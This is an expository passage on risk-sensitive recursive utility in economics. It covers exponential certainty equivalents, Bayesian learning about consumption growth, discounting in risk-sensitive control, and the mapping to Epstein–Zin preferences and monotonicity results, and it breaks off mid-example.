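# Risk-sensitive recursive preferences when parameters must be learned, compared with expected utility and Epstein–Zin

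## Recursive utility, certainty equivalents and learning: the background

Recursive utility is a way of valuing an uncertain future one period at a time. Today's value combines current consumption with a summary of how good tomorrow might be. Economists use it mainly in macroeconomics and finance, to model saving and the prices of risky assets. Tjalling Koopmans worked out a version without risk in 1960, David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed one with risk in 1978, and Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin extended the Kreps–Porteus version to infinite horizons in 1989. Discounted expected utility, the standard model of choice over time, is the simplest form of recursive utility.

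### Valuing a consumption stream

A consumption stream is a sequence C_0, C_1, C_2 and so on, the amounts a person consumes in each period, with the later amounts random. Period utility, u(C_t), measures how much good one period's consumption does. People are impatient, so a unit of utility one period ahead counts for only β today, and a unit two periods ahead for β². The number β is the discount factor and lies between 0 and 1. Adding everything up and averaging over what might happen gives

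V_0 = E_0 [ u(C_0) + β u(C_1) + β² u(C_2) + … ]

where E_t is the expectation given what the person knows at date t. As Backus, Routledge and Zin (2005), in *Exotic Preferences for Macroeconomists*, point out, behaviour then depends on only three things: the discount factor, the probabilities and the function u.

A typical value of β for quarterly models is 0.994. Utility 25 years away then still gets a weight of 0.55, and all future quarters together weigh about 166 times as much as the current one. Almost all of V comes from future utility, so small changes in beliefs about the distant future can matter a lot.

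To turn the sum into a recursion, take out the first term. What remains is β times the same sum started one period later, so

V_t = u(C_t) + β E_t V_{t+1}.

Sargent and Stachurski (2024), in *Dynamic Programming*, show that the sum and the recursion assign the same value to a consumption path. With log utility, u(C) = log C, and log consumption growing by μ per period on average, the solution is

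V_t = log C_t / (1 − β) + β μ / (1 − β)²

and substituting this into both sides of the recursion confirms it. The second term is large. At β = 0.994 the multiplier on μ is about 27,600, against 167 on log consumption itself.

Sargent and Stachurski imagine a job for life with two possible pay schemes. Under one, the boss tosses a coin on the first morning to decide whether the worker gets $10,000 a day or $1 a day for life. Under the other, the boss tosses a coin every morning to decide that day's pay. Most people would prefer one scheme to the other, but discounted expected utility gives both the same value whatever u and β are. Each day offers an even chance of $10,000 or $1 under both schemes, and the expectation of the discounted sum depends only on each day's odds. Paul Samuelson, who popularised the formula, called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people behave according to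 it.

### Certainty equivalents and risk aversion

The certainty equivalent of a gamble over consumption C is the sure amount x that a person values the same as the gamble, so u(x) = E u(C). If u is concave, meaning that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before, x is less than the gamble's average, and the difference is what the person would give up to avoid the risk.

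Relative risk aversion, γ = −C u''(C)/u'(C), measures how strongly u curves, in proportional terms. Power utility, u(C) = C^(1−γ)/(1−γ), has the same γ at every level of consumption, and log utility is the case γ = 1. For an even chance of consuming 50 or 150, which averages 100, the certainty equivalent is 86.6 when γ = 1 and 75 when γ = 2. When γ = 10 it is 54, only slightly above the worst outcome.

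Risks to a whole country's consumption are much smaller than that. Backus and colleagues show that when log consumption is normal with variance s², the certainty equivalent is below average consumption by a proportion of roughly γs²/2. US consumption per head grew with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percent a year between 1929 and 2011, so with γ = 10, one year's risk lowers the certainty equivalent by only about a quarter of one percent. Any theory in which people care a lot about aggregate risk must therefore get that concern from something other than the next year's risk.

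### Willingness to move consumption between dates

The elasticity of intertemporal substitution (EIS), written ψ, is about timing. It measures how much planned consumption growth rises when the interest rate rises, and one can ask about it in a world with no risk at all. Suppose a person can give up one unit of consumption now and get R units next period for certain. At the best plan, no small trade of this kind helps any more, so u'(C_t) = βR u'(C_{t+1}). Under power utility u'(C) = C^(−γ), and taking logs gives

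log(C_{t+1}/C_t) = (1/γ)(log β + log R).

A one-point rise in the interest rate raises planned growth by 1/γ points, so ψ = 1/γ. With γ = 10, an increase in the interest rate from 2 to 5 percent raises planned growth by only 0.3 points.

Expected utility sums u across possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and then across dates, discounted by β. The concavity of u penalises unevenness in both sums, so someone who dislikes variation in consumption across outcomes must dislike variation across dates to exactly the same degree. This link follows from using one function for both purposes, not from anything about people's preferences.

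The tie between risk aversion and the EIS caused confusion in empirical work. In 1983 Lars Hansen and Kenneth Singleton in effect regressed consumption growth on asset returns and read the coefficient as the reciprocal of risk aversion. Hall (1985), in *Real Interest and Consumption*, argued that the coefficient is better read as the EIS, since changes in consumption over time should reflect preferences about timing more than attitudes to risk. He built on a 1978 idea of Larry Selden's, which uses one function to turn a random consumption level into its certainty equivalent and another to trade off consumption between dates. When both are power functions, the combination reduces to expected utility only if ψ = 1/γ.

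The modern form keeps this division. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (Montrucchio and Stanca, 2026) describes recursive utility in terms of a time aggregator, which combines current consumption with the future, and a certainty equivalent, which reduces the uncertain future to one number. The certainty equivalent applies to next period's *value*, V_{t+1}, which already accounts for all later periods, rather than to next period's consumption. Sargent and Stachurski call an operation a certainty equivalent if it returns a sure amount unchanged and never assigns a prospect a lower value than one that is worse in every state.

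The ordinary expectation E_t V_{t+1} passes both tests, so expected utility fits the scheme. But it is unusual because a person can be very averse to risk in consumption, through u, and still be neutral about risk in value, so that a gamble over V_{t+1} is worth exactly its average. Other certainty equivalents drop that neutrality. The Epstein–Zin recursion sets γ and ψ separately, and the risk-sensitive recursion uses an exponential certainty equivalent to penalize spread in future value.

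### Learning from data

All of this takes the probabilities as given. In practice, people don't know the economy's average growth rate and have to estimate it as they go.

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes beliefs about the unknown parameter before the data arrive. For each possible parameter value, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed data given that value, then rescales the results so that they total 1. The result is the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next observation. Averaging the forecast for the next observation over the posterior gives the predictive distribution, which the learner should use wherever E_t appears in the recursion.

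The running example comes from Collin-Dufresne, Johannes and Lochstoer (2016), in *Parameter Learning in General Equilibrium*. Log consumption growth, g_{t+1} = log(C_{t+1}/C_t), follows

g_{t+1} = μ + σ ε_{t+1}

where the shocks ε are independent standard normal draws. The person knows the volatility σ but not the mean μ. (Treating σ as known is a real simplification, because learning about σ under the usual priors gives the predictive distribution fat tails.) Beliefs about μ at date t are normal with mean m_t and variance A_t σ². So A_t measures ignorance in units of one period's shock variance, and 1/A_t has a handy reading as the number of observations that the beliefs are worth. Someone who began with no idea at all and has seen t periods of data has A_t = 1/t, and m_t is then the sample average.

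The predictive distribution of g_{t+1} is normal with mean m_t and variance σ²(1 + A_t). Breheny, in *Bayesian Modeling in Biostatistics*, explains this kind of result by adding two independent normal quantities, which here are the shock, with variance σ², and the error in the person's estimate of μ, with variance A_t σ².

When g_{t+1} arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves in μ, one centred on m_t and the other on g_{t+1}. The product is another bell curve. Collecting the terms in μ² and in μ gives its precision (the reciprocal of its variance) and its centre:

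1/A_{t+1} = 1/A_t + 1

m_{t+1} = [ (1/A_t) m_t + g_{t+1} ] / (1/A_t + 1)

The new mean is a weighted average of the old estimate, which counts as 1/A_t observations, and the new observation, which counts as one. Equivalently, the estimate moves by a fraction A_t/(1 + A_t) of the surprise, g_{t+1} − m_t.

Suppose a period is a year, σ = 2.2 percent, and after ten years of data the person has m_t = 1.8 percent and A_t = 0.1. The standard deviation of beliefs about μ is 0.70 points, and that of the forecast for next year's growth is 2.31 points, barely more than the 2.2 faced by someone who knew μ. If consumption then falls by 2.6 percent, 4.4 points below the estimate, the new mean is (10 × 1.8 − 2.6)/11 = 1.4 percent. The new A is 1/11, and the standard deviation of beliefs falls to 0.66 points. After a century of data, the same surprise would have moved the estimate by only 0.04 points.

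### Why revisions are expected to last

Suppose the person in the example asks, just after the bad year, what their estimate will be in twenty years. Their best forecast is 1.4. They know the estimate will almost certainly differ from that, but they can't say in which direction.

The estimate m_t is a martingale, meaning that its expected value at any later date is its current value. Each update moves the estimate by a fraction of the surprise, which has expected value zero because m_t is already the forecast of g_{t+1}. So E_t m_{t+1} = m_t, and repeating the step covers every later date. The result does not depend on normal distributions, because any posterior mean is E_t[μ], and today's expectation of tomorrow's expectation of μ is today's expectation of μ.

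The next revision has standard deviation σA_t/√(1 + A_t), which is 0.21 points in the example before the bad year. Its variance equals the amount by which the variance of beliefs about μ will fall. The gap between μ and the person's current estimate is therefore the sum of all future revisions, none of which can be predicted.

The effect on long-range forecasts is large. If the person knew μ, the bad year would lower their forecast of log consumption by 4.4 points at every later date. A learner also cuts forecast growth by 0.4 points in every year after, so their forecast of log consumption twenty years ahead falls by 12.4 points. Collin-Dufresne and colleagues call such revisions "subjective" long-run risks. The revisions are permanent only in the learner's beliefs. If the true μ is 1.8 percent, an outsider who knows it expects next year's estimate to rise from 1.40 to about 1.43, and actual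 consumption growth is no more predictable than before.

An unknown growth rate is thus much like the boss's single coin. One draw, made long ago, affects every later date, and the person learns the result only gradually. Discounted expected utility gave the single coin and the daily coin the same value. With log utility, it also ignores uncertainty about μ, since the solution above holds with m_t in place of μ and does not depend on A_t. The value is the same whether a person knows μ exactly or has almost no idea of it, as long as the best guess is the same. What changes when the parameters are still unknown but a certainty equivalent that penalizes risk in value replaces the expectation in the recursion?

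## The risk-sensitive recursion and its exponential certainty equivalent

The risk-sensitive recursion differs from expected utility in one term. Expected utility adds β E_t V_{t+1}, the discounted average of tomorrow's value, to today's utility U_t. The risk-sensitive recursion swaps that average for an exponential one:

V_t = U_t − βθ log E_t exp(−V_{t+1}/θ)

U_t is log C_t, and the penalty parameter θ is positive. The smaller θ is, the more the person dislikes risk in future value. For someone still learning the growth rate, E_t averages over the predictive distribution, so uncertainty about that rate counts as risk, along with the ordinary shocks.

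The part that β multiplies is the entropic certainty equivalent. For any random value V, write it as

Q_θ(V) = −θ log E exp(−V/θ).

*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) derives the certainty equivalent from an exponential utility function. With u(v) = −exp(−v/θ), the certainty equivalent of V is the x that solves u(x) = E u(V). The curvature −u''(v)/u'(v) equals 1/θ at every v, so the person is equally averse to a gamble of a given size in value whether life is going well or badly.

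### How the certainty equivalent behaves

Suppose a fair coin toss will make future value either 0 or 10, and θ = 5. The exponential terms are exp(0) = 1 and exp(−2) = 0.135, which average 0.568. The log of 0.568 is −0.566, and multiplying by −5 gives 2.83. The mean is 5, so the person would give up 2.17 units of value to avoid the toss. The same toss at other values of θ:

| θ | Certainty equivalent | Mean minus variance/(2θ) |
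|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 10 | 3.80 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 2.83 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 1.37 | −1.25 |
| 1 | 0.69 | −7.50 |

The last column is exact for a normal gamble. If V is normal with mean m and variance s², then E exp(−V/θ) = exp(−m/θ + s²/(2θ²)), and applying −θ log to both sides gives

Q_θ(V) = m − s²/(2θ).

A coin toss is not normally distributed, so the formula is only an approximation here. It works well when the stakes are small compared with θ. At θ = 2 it gives a value below the worst possible outcome, and a certainty equivalent cannot be that low.

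When θ is very large, exp(−V/θ) is close to 1 − V/θ, so Q_θ(V) approaches the ordinary mean. When θ is close to zero, the worst outcome dominates the exponential average. If that outcome has probability p, the certainty equivalent is roughly the worst outcome plus θ log(1/p), which for the coin is 0.69θ. For any θ in between, Sargent and Stachurski prove that Q_θ(V) is below the mean whenever V is risky.

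Variance alone is a poor guide when outcomes are lopsided. The coin has mean 5 and variance 25. So does a gamble that pays 6.67 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and so does its mirror image, which pays 3.33 with probability 0.9 and 20 otherwise. At θ = 5 the coin is worth 2.83, the gamble with the rare loss 0.12, and the gamble with the rare gain 3.84. With even worse tails the exponential average can be infinite. Hansen and Sargent (2005), in *Recursive robust estimation and control without commitment*, who use the same formula with the same θ, then set the certainty equivalent to minus infinity. (They also derive the formula as a worst-case expected value with a penalty for straying from the person's model.)

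Adding a sure amount c to V raises the certainty equivalent by exactly c, because the factor exp(−c/θ) comes out of the expectation. A coin toss between 100 and 110 is worth 102.83. Multiplying is different. A toss between 0 and 20 is worth 3.37, nowhere near twice 2.83. In general, for a positive k,

Q_θ(kV) = k Q_{θ/k}(V),

so doubling the stakes has the same effect as halving θ. Two independent tosses between 0 and 10, on the other hand, are worth 2 × 2.83 = 5.66 together, since the exponential average of a sum of independent gambles is the product of their averages.

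### One coin or many

This separates risk aversion from intertemporal substitution, which expected utility cannot do. Suppose a day on $1 has utility 0, a day on $10,000 has utility 1, and β = 0.9.

If the boss tosses once for life, value after the toss is either 0 or 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. This is the gamble from the table, so at θ = 5 the job is worth 2.83 just before the toss. If the boss tosses every morning, each day's gamble is between 0 and 1 and has a certainty equivalent of 0.475. Let w be the job's value just before a toss. This value is the same every morning, so w = 0.475 + 0.9w, which gives w = 4.75. Expected utility gives 5 for both jobs.

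The certainty equivalent's deduction for risk depends on how long shocks affect utility. Sargent and Stachurski solve a case where the shocks are normal and period utility drifts back to its average, keeping a fraction ρ of any deviation from one period to the next. A one-standard-deviation shock, of size σ, then changes value by σ/(1 − ρβ), and in each period the certainty equivalent subtracts σ²/[2θ(1 − ρβ)²] from expected value. At β = 0.994, with σ and θ fixed, this deduction is about 480 times larger when ρ = 0.96 than when ρ = 0.

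Permanent shocks are the extreme case, and consumption growth with a known mean μ is an example. Guess that V_t = a log C_t + b. Then V_{t+1} is normal with variance a²σ², and matching terms on both sides of the recursion gives a = 1/(1 − β) and

V_t = log C_t/(1 − β) + β/(1 − β)² × [ μ − σ²/(2θ(1 − β)) ].

So risk lowers value exactly as a cut in the growth rate would. With β = 0.994, quarterly shocks of 1.1 percent and θ = 10, the cut is 0.10 percentage points a quarter, out of average growth of about 0.45 percent. At θ = ∞ the cut is zero, and the solution is the same as under expected utility.

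### The exponential of a summed cost

Control engineers used exponential averages before economists did. In their standard problem, a controller steers a system that responds linearly to the controller's actions and to random shocks, and tries to minimize an expected loss that is quadratic in the distance from a target. The best rule for this problem does not depend on the size of the shocks. In a numerical example from QuantEcon's online lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, raising the noise from zero to three times the baseline increases the expected loss but leaves the rule unchanged.

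David Jacobson changed this in 1973 by minimising the expected exponential of the total cost. Shaiju and Petersen, in *A Formula for the Optimal Cost in the General Discrete-Time LEQG Problem*, credit Jacobson with the case where the controller sees the state of the system, and credit Peter Whittle (1981) with the case where it sees only noisy measurements. In terms of utility, with no discounting, the objective is

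−θ log E_0 exp( −(U_0 + U_1 + … + U_T)/θ ).

By any date t, the earlier utilities are known, so they factor out of the expectation and don't affect later choices. The remaining problem has the same objective and the same θ, starting at t. Working backwards therefore gives V_t = U_t + Q_θ(V_{t+1}), which is the risk-sensitive recursion with β = 1.

### Why caution fades under discounting

Economists want to discount, and the obvious way to do it is to discount inside the sum:

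−θ log E_0 exp( −(U_0 + βU_1 + β²U_2 + …)/θ ).

At date t the earlier terms drop out as before. The remaining ones are β^t times S_t, where S_t = U_t + βU_{t+1} + … is the discounted sum as seen from date t. By the scaling rule,

Q_θ(β^t S_t) = β^t Q_{θ/β^t}(S_t).

The factor β^t in front doesn't affect choices, but the new penalty parameter does. At date t, a person with this objective behaves like someone with penalty θ/β^t, which grows without limit. At β = 0.994 a quarter, the effective penalty is 1.8θ after 25 years and 11θ after a century. This happens because the objective discounts every gamble to date 0, which makes distant gambles small, not because the person becomes more tolerant of gambles of a given size.

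Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, give an example of how this affects behaviour. Every second period a player enters a lottery with a prize of 7, paid one period later. The player can pay 1 for an 80 percent chance of winning, enter free with a 50 percent chance, or receive 1 and have a 20 percent chance. With β = 0.95 and θ = 1, the best plan is to take the payment in the first four lotteries and pay the fee in every later one.

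With θ = 1 and a prize this big, the formula for small θ is nearly exact. Taking the payment is worth about 1 + log(1/0.8) = 1.22, and paying the fee is worth log(1/0.2) − 1 = 0.61. By the fifth lottery the effective θ is 1.5, which is large enough to change the choice. The whole plan is worth 22.8, against 21.4 for paying the fee from the start. Bäuerle and colleagues prove that with finitely many states and actions, the best plan always settles, after a finite number of periods, on a rule that is also optimal for a risk-neutral player. With infinitely many states, it may never settle.

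The player may also abandon the plan. Suppose the player starts afresh at the fifth lottery, with the same objective and θ = 1. The comparison is again 1.22 against 0.61, so the player takes the payment they had originally planned to refuse. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) has a similar case, in which a traveller's preference between two routes reverses only because time has passed. So under this objective, people either break their plans or have a level of caution that depends on how long ago they made them.

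Some authors have avoided the problem by changing other parts of the model. Vitale (2014), in *Optimal Monetary Policy for a Pessimistic Central Bank*, describes two attempts by Rick van der Ploeg. One drops discounting. The other lets the variance of the shocks grow by a factor of 1/β every period, which exactly offsets the fading. Vitale objects that the volatility of the shocks then explodes.

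### Discounting outside the exponential

The repair that lasted came from Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent in 1995. Hansen and Sargent (2014), in *Discounted Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Control*, a reprint of that paper, observe that with the discounted sum the effects of the risk parameter "wear off" and the decision rules drift towards the ordinary ones. The discounted sum also has a recursive form, which makes the repair easy to see. Write θ_t for θ/β^t, the effective penalty at date t:

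Discounted sum: V_t = U_t − βθ_{t+1} log E_t exp(−V_{t+1}/θ_{t+1})

Hansen and Sargent: V_t = U_t − βθ log E_t exp(−V_{t+1}/θ)

The only difference is that θ is constant. The equation is then the same at every date, so the best rule depends on the state and not the date. Bahrami and colleagues state that, in problems with finitely many states, one fixed rule is optimal from every starting point, even compared with rules that use the whole history. In the lottery example, constant θ = 1 gives 1.21 for taking the payment and 0.53 for paying the fee every time, so the player never switches.

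Vitale applies the recursion to a central bank that wants to keep inflation and output near their targets. The bank's interest-rate rule then depends on the variance of the shocks, which it doesn't under the ordinary quadratic cost. The rule stays the same over time and reacts more strongly to inflation and output than the ordinary rule does, so inflation is less volatile.

A constant θ is particularly useful for studying learning. As data arrive, a learner's uncertainty about growth shrinks, and so does the effect of that uncertainty on behaviour. If θ were rising over the same years, we could not tell how much of the change in behaviour came from better knowledge and how much from the discounting.

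The recursion also has drawbacks. Sargent and Stachurski note that with finite θ the value no longer equals any discounted sum, so people can't describe these as preferences over one lifetime total. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, a 2023 overview of this type of choice problem, finds that a certainty equivalent is somewhat easier to interpret when applied once, to the total, than when applied at every step. Bahrami and colleagues consider the two objectives not directly comparable and say the choice depends on the application. That seems too neutral here, because a person who lives for decades and keeps re-planning needs preferences that don't depend on the starting date.

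A more practical problem is the amount of data needed. Bahrami and colleagues study a decision maker who has to find a good rule from a fixed set of past observations, and prove that in the worst case the number of observations needed grows exponentially in 1/(θ(1 − β)). At β = 0.9, their lower bound is about 1.4 times the risk-neutral one for θ = 5, and about 220 times for θ = 1. This is probably because value depends heavily on rare bad outcomes when θ is small, and a modest record may contain few or none.

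### Conventions, and what θ measures

Notation differs across papers in this area. Bahrami and colleagues note that authors don't even agree on the sign of the risk parameter, and they themselves use β for that parameter and γ for the discount factor. QuantEcon's certainty-equivalence lecture, which draws on Hansen and Sargent's work, uses a negative risk parameter σ and sets θ = −1/σ. The exponent there contains σ/2, as it does in QuantEcon's *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing*, which follows a 1999 paper by Hansen, Sargent and Thomas Tallarini. The entropic penalty parameter is therefore −2/σ. The lecture's θ is half as large because it multiplies the squared shift in the mean of a shock, and relative entropy is half that square. *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) also has the factor of two, and applies the formula to costs.

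Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, puts the discount factor δ inside the exponential. Although this resembles the discounted sum, his risk parameter ρ is the same at every date, so the agent's caution does not fade over time.

| Source | Certainty equivalent | Cautious when | Equals θ above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sargent and Stachurski | (1/θ) log E exp(θV) | θ < 0 | −1/θ |
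| Bahrami and colleagues | −(1/β) log E exp(−βV) | β > 0 | 1/β |
| Bäuerle and colleagues | (1/γ) log E exp(γV) | γ < 0 | −1/γ |
| QuantEcon | (2/σ) log E exp(σV/2) | σ < 0 | −2/σ |
| *Risk-averse autonomous systems* | −(2/θ) log E exp(−θV/2), V a cost | θ < 0 | −2/θ |
| Vitale (2013) | (2/ρ) log E exp(δρV/2), V a cost, discounting included | ρ > 0 | 2/(δρ) |

Interpreting θ requires knowing the scale of period utility. Multiplying U_t by a constant leaves behaviour unchanged under expected utility, but under the risk-sensitive recursion it changes behaviour unless θ is multiplied by the same constant. Many papers use (1 − β) log C_t as period utility so that value stays on the scale of log consumption. At β = 0.994, θ = 10 with period utility log C_t represents the same preferences as θ = 0.06 with period utility (1 − β) log C_t.

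For the same reason, θ is not a coefficient of relative risk aversion. It governs attitudes to risk in V, and the curvature of log C_t adds aversion to risk in consumption, so a person with θ = ∞ still has relative risk aversion of 1. How much θ adds to that depends on β, and the comparison with Epstein–Zin preferences shows how to convert θ into a coefficient of relative risk aversion. With θ = 5 and β = 0.994, a person would permanently give up about 0.16 percent of consumption to avoid an even chance that log consumption will be 0.01 higher or 0.01 lower forever. With the same θ and β = 0.95, they would give up about 0.02 percent.

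## How it compares with the Epstein–Zin recursion

Epstein and Zin measured value in units of consumption, so γ and ψ appear in their recursion as parameters and nobody has to work them out from θ. With J_t for value at date t, the recursion is

J_t = [ (1 − β) C_t^(1−1/ψ) + β (E_t J_{t+1}^(1−γ))^((1−1/ψ)/(1−γ)) ]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

It is easier to read in two steps:

M_t = (E_t J_{t+1}^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

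J_t = [ (1 − β) C_t^(1−1/ψ) + β M_t^(1−1/ψ) ]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

M_t is the certainty equivalent of tomorrow's value, calculated with power utility and risk aversion γ. The time aggregator averages today's consumption and M_t, with weights 1 − β and β, and ψ determines the kind of average. When ψ is very large, the aggregator takes an ordinary average, so a good future fully makes up for a poor present. When ψ is close to zero, J_t is close to the smaller of C_t and M_t. Sargent and Stachurski list asset pricing, monetary policy, climate policy and pension plans among the recursion's uses in economics.

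### How γ and ψ come apart

Without risk, M_t equals J_{t+1}, so γ drops out. Raising both sides of the recursion to the power 1 − 1/ψ then turns it into a discounted sum of C^(1−1/ψ), which is power utility with an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of ψ.

To isolate the effect of γ, suppose a coin toss tomorrow will set consumption at either 50 or 150 forever. A constant stream of c has value J = c, so M_t is the certainty equivalent of an even chance of 50 or 150. With γ = 10, this certainty equivalent is still 54, whatever ψ is. A person with γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 is therefore as cautious about this toss as the expected-utility person with γ = 10. But when the interest rate rises from 2 to 5 percent, the person with ψ = 1.5 raises planned consumption growth by 4.3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for the expected-utility person.

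If γ = 1/ψ, the exponent on the expectation equals 1 and the recursion becomes

J_t^(1−γ) = (1 − β) C_t^(1−γ) + β E_t J_{t+1}^(1−γ)

which is expected utility with power utility. Any other γ also gives the person a preference about when they learn the outcome of a gamble, and Montrucchio and Stanca note that γ > 1/ψ means preferring to learn early.

### The one case where the recursions coincide

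Suppose ψ = 1. The exponent 1 − 1/ψ is then zero and the time aggregator needs a limit. For a small exponent r, x^r is close to 1 + r log x, so the expression in brackets is close to 1 + r[(1 − β) log C_t + β log M_t]. Raising it to the power 1/r gives, in the limit,

J_t = C_t^(1−β) M_t^β

Taking logs and writing out M_t,

log J_t = (1 − β) log C_t + [β/(1 − γ)] log E_t exp((1 − γ) log J_{t+1})

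This is the risk-sensitive recursion for V_t = log J_t, with period utility (1 − β) log C_t and

θ = 1/(γ − 1).

To get back to period utility log C_t, divide everything by 1 − β. Value is now V_t = log J_t/(1 − β), the exponent becomes (1 − γ)(1 − β)V_{t+1}, and

θ = 1/((γ − 1)(1 − β)).

Neither taking logs nor dividing by a positive number changes the ranking of plans, so the two recursions represent the same preferences. At γ = 1, the penalty θ is infinite and both recursions are expected utility with log utility. With γ below 1, θ would be negative and the person would seek risk in future value.

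In *Risk-sensitive real business cycles* (2000), Thomas Tallarini used this equivalence to raise risk aversion in a business cycle model while holding the EIS at 1. His period utility is log C_t, and his exponent contains (1 − β)(1 − χ), where χ is his symbol for γ. He describes χ as risk aversion towards "atemporal wealth gambles", meaning gambles over wealth that are settled at once. Defining σ = 2(1 − β)(1 − χ) let him solve the model with the methods Hansen and Sargent had published in 1995. QuantEcon's lectures use the same σ.

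### Why the same θ can mean very different risk aversion

Solving the mapping for γ when period utility is log C_t gives

γ = 1 + 1/(θ(1 − β)).

Suppose β = 0.96 and 1/θ = 1, which looks like a moderate amount of caution. The formula gives γ = 26. If period utility is (1 − β) log C_t instead, the same θ gives γ = 2. In the coin toss between 50 and 150 for ever, a person with γ = 2 would settle for 75 a period, and a person with γ = 26 would settle for 51.4. Anyone who takes θ from a paper that uses one convention and puts it into a program that uses the other will get the wrong γ, and no error message will appear.

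Changing the length of a period causes the same problem. With θ = 25 and log C_t as period utility, an annual β of 0.96 gives γ = 2 and a quarterly β of 0.99 gives γ = 5. A quarterly model adds up four times as many period utilities, so value and the gambles over it are about four times as large.

The formula also explains why a person with θ = 5 would give up so much more to avoid a small permanent gamble when β is 0.994 than when it is 0.95. Their risk aversion is 34 at the higher β and 5 at the lower. Tallarini's plots go up to γ = 50 with β = 0.995, which corresponds to a θ of about 4.

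For permanent shocks to consumption, the conversion also simplifies the cut in growth equivalent to the risk, from σ²/(2θ(1 − β)) to (γ − 1)σ²/2. The second expression does not contain the discount factor, which is a good reason to report γ as well as θ.

### Rescaling consumption and adding to utility

When ψ ≠ 1, the two recursions represent different preferences but have the same structure. With v_t = J_t^(1−1/ψ)/(1 − 1/ψ), the Epstein–Zin recursion, like the risk-sensitive one, sets value equal to period utility plus β times a certainty equivalent of next period's value. The certainty equivalent uses a power function of v_{t+1} in the Epstein–Zin recursion and an exponential function in the risk-sensitive one. Multiplying every outcome by a positive constant multiplies the power certainty equivalent by that constant, while adding a constant to every outcome adds the same constant to the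 exponential one. Neither certainty equivalent has the other's property unless the person is neutral to risk in value.

For an Epstein–Zin person, doubling consumption at every date and in every state doubles J_t and leaves every choice between proportional gambles as it was. A risk-sensitive person with period utility C^(1−1/ψ)/(1 − 1/ψ) changes as they get richer. For a gamble over permanent levels of consumption near c, their relative risk aversion is

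1/ψ + c^(1−1/ψ)/(θ(1 − β)).

At ψ = 1, the level of consumption drops out and the formula is the one for γ above. At other values of ψ, the level matters a lot. For example, if θ is set so that risk aversion is 10 today and consumption grows by 2 percent a year for a century, risk aversion rises to 18.7 with ψ = 1.5 and falls to 3.1 with ψ = 0.5.

In exchange, adding a constant λ to period utility changes no decision under the risk-sensitive recursion, because it raises V_t by λ/(1 − β) in every state. This is useful once people can die, because the modeller must then set how much better it is to be alive than dead. In *Recursive Preferences, the Value of Life, and Household Finance*, Bommier, Harenberg and colleagues (2020) set the utility of death to zero, which is harmless under the risk-sensitive recursion, and choose the utility of living to match what people pay to reduce their risk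 of dying. They point out that the usual Epstein–Zin model of household saving, with γ above 1, in effect gives death infinite value, so a better chance of survival makes the person worse off.

With log utility, multiplying consumption by k adds log k to utility. Rescaling consumption is then the same as shifting utility by a constant, so one recursion can be invariant to both.

### Monotonicity

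If plan A would give a person with monotone preferences a better consumption stream than plan B in every possible outcome, they also prefer A before the outcome is known. They judge "better" by their own ranking of consumption streams without risk.

Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017), in *On Monotone Recursive Preferences*, worked out which recursive preferences are monotone. Besides recursivity and monotonicity, they assume that preferences are continuous and that people prefer more consumption to less when there is no risk. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, break recursivity down into dynamic consistency, history independence and stationarity. Dynamic consistency means that the person doesn't later overturn a plan they made in advance. History independence means that past consumption shared by two plans doesn't affect the choice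 between their futures. Stationarity means that shifting both plans by the same number of periods doesn't affect the choice between them.

By the theorem, such preferences always have a utility scale on which value takes one of two forms. Here I is the certainty equivalent and V' is next period's value.

- V = u(c) + βI(V'), where I(V' + a) = I(V') + a for any constant a.
- V = u(c) + b(c)I(V'), where the discount factor b(c) varies with consumption, and I also satisfies I(kV') = kI(V') for positive k.

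Many certainty equivalents let constants pass through in this way. If the certainty equivalent also has to come from an expected-utility function φ, as in Kreps and Porteus's preferences, then φ must be linear or exponential. If multiples pass through too, φ must be linear. Exponential φ gives the risk-sensitive recursion. Linear φ gives ordinary discounted utility when the discount factor is fixed, and Uzawa preferences when it varies with consumption. Antoine Bommier and François Le Grand had already reached this result for Kreps–Porteus preferences in *A Robust Approach to Risk Aversion* (2014). Since the linear cases are all expected utility, the risk-sensitive recursion is the only Kreps–Porteus model that is monotone and allows risk aversion to vary separately from the EIS.

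When the discount factor is fixed, monotonicity requires that adding a constant to next period's value in every state adds the same constant to its certainty equivalent, I. Suppose consumption today is c for certain and next period's value in state s is x_s. Once the person knows the state, lifetime value is u(c) + βx_s. Under monotonicity, the value of a plan before the state is known can depend only on the list of these lifetime values. Raising x_s by a in every state adds βa to each value on the list. Raising consumption today until u(c) is higher by βa produces the same list, so the two changes must be equally good. The first gives a value of u(c) + βI(x + a), and the second gives u(c) + βa + βI(x). Setting them equal gives I(x + a) = I(x) + a.

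The hard part is proving that some utility scale makes the time aggregator this simple. Bommier, Kochov and Le Grand (2017) prove this in *Supplement to "On Monotone Recursive Preferences"* by solving a system of functional equations.

Marinacci and colleagues prove a similar theorem for people who don't know the probabilities, and they extend it to people who learn. The certainty equivalent may then depend on the data seen so far, but adding a constant to every possible future value still raises it by that constant.

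### An Epstein–Zin person who prefers the worse plan

Adding a constant to future value in every state doesn't raise the Epstein–Zin certainty equivalent by the same amount unless ψ = 1 or γ = 1/ψ, so the preferences must sometimes violate monotonicity. *A Bird in the Hand is Worth Two in the Grave* (Bommier, Harenberg and Le Grand, 2016) gives an example with two periods, no discounting, ψ = 2 and γ = 1.5. Lifetime value is √c_0 plus the certainty equivalent 1/E[1/√c_1]. When c_1 is known, lifetime value is √c_0 + √c_1.

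Plan A pays 4 today and then 1 or 7, depending on a fair coin. Plan B pays 2 today and then 2.5 or 9.

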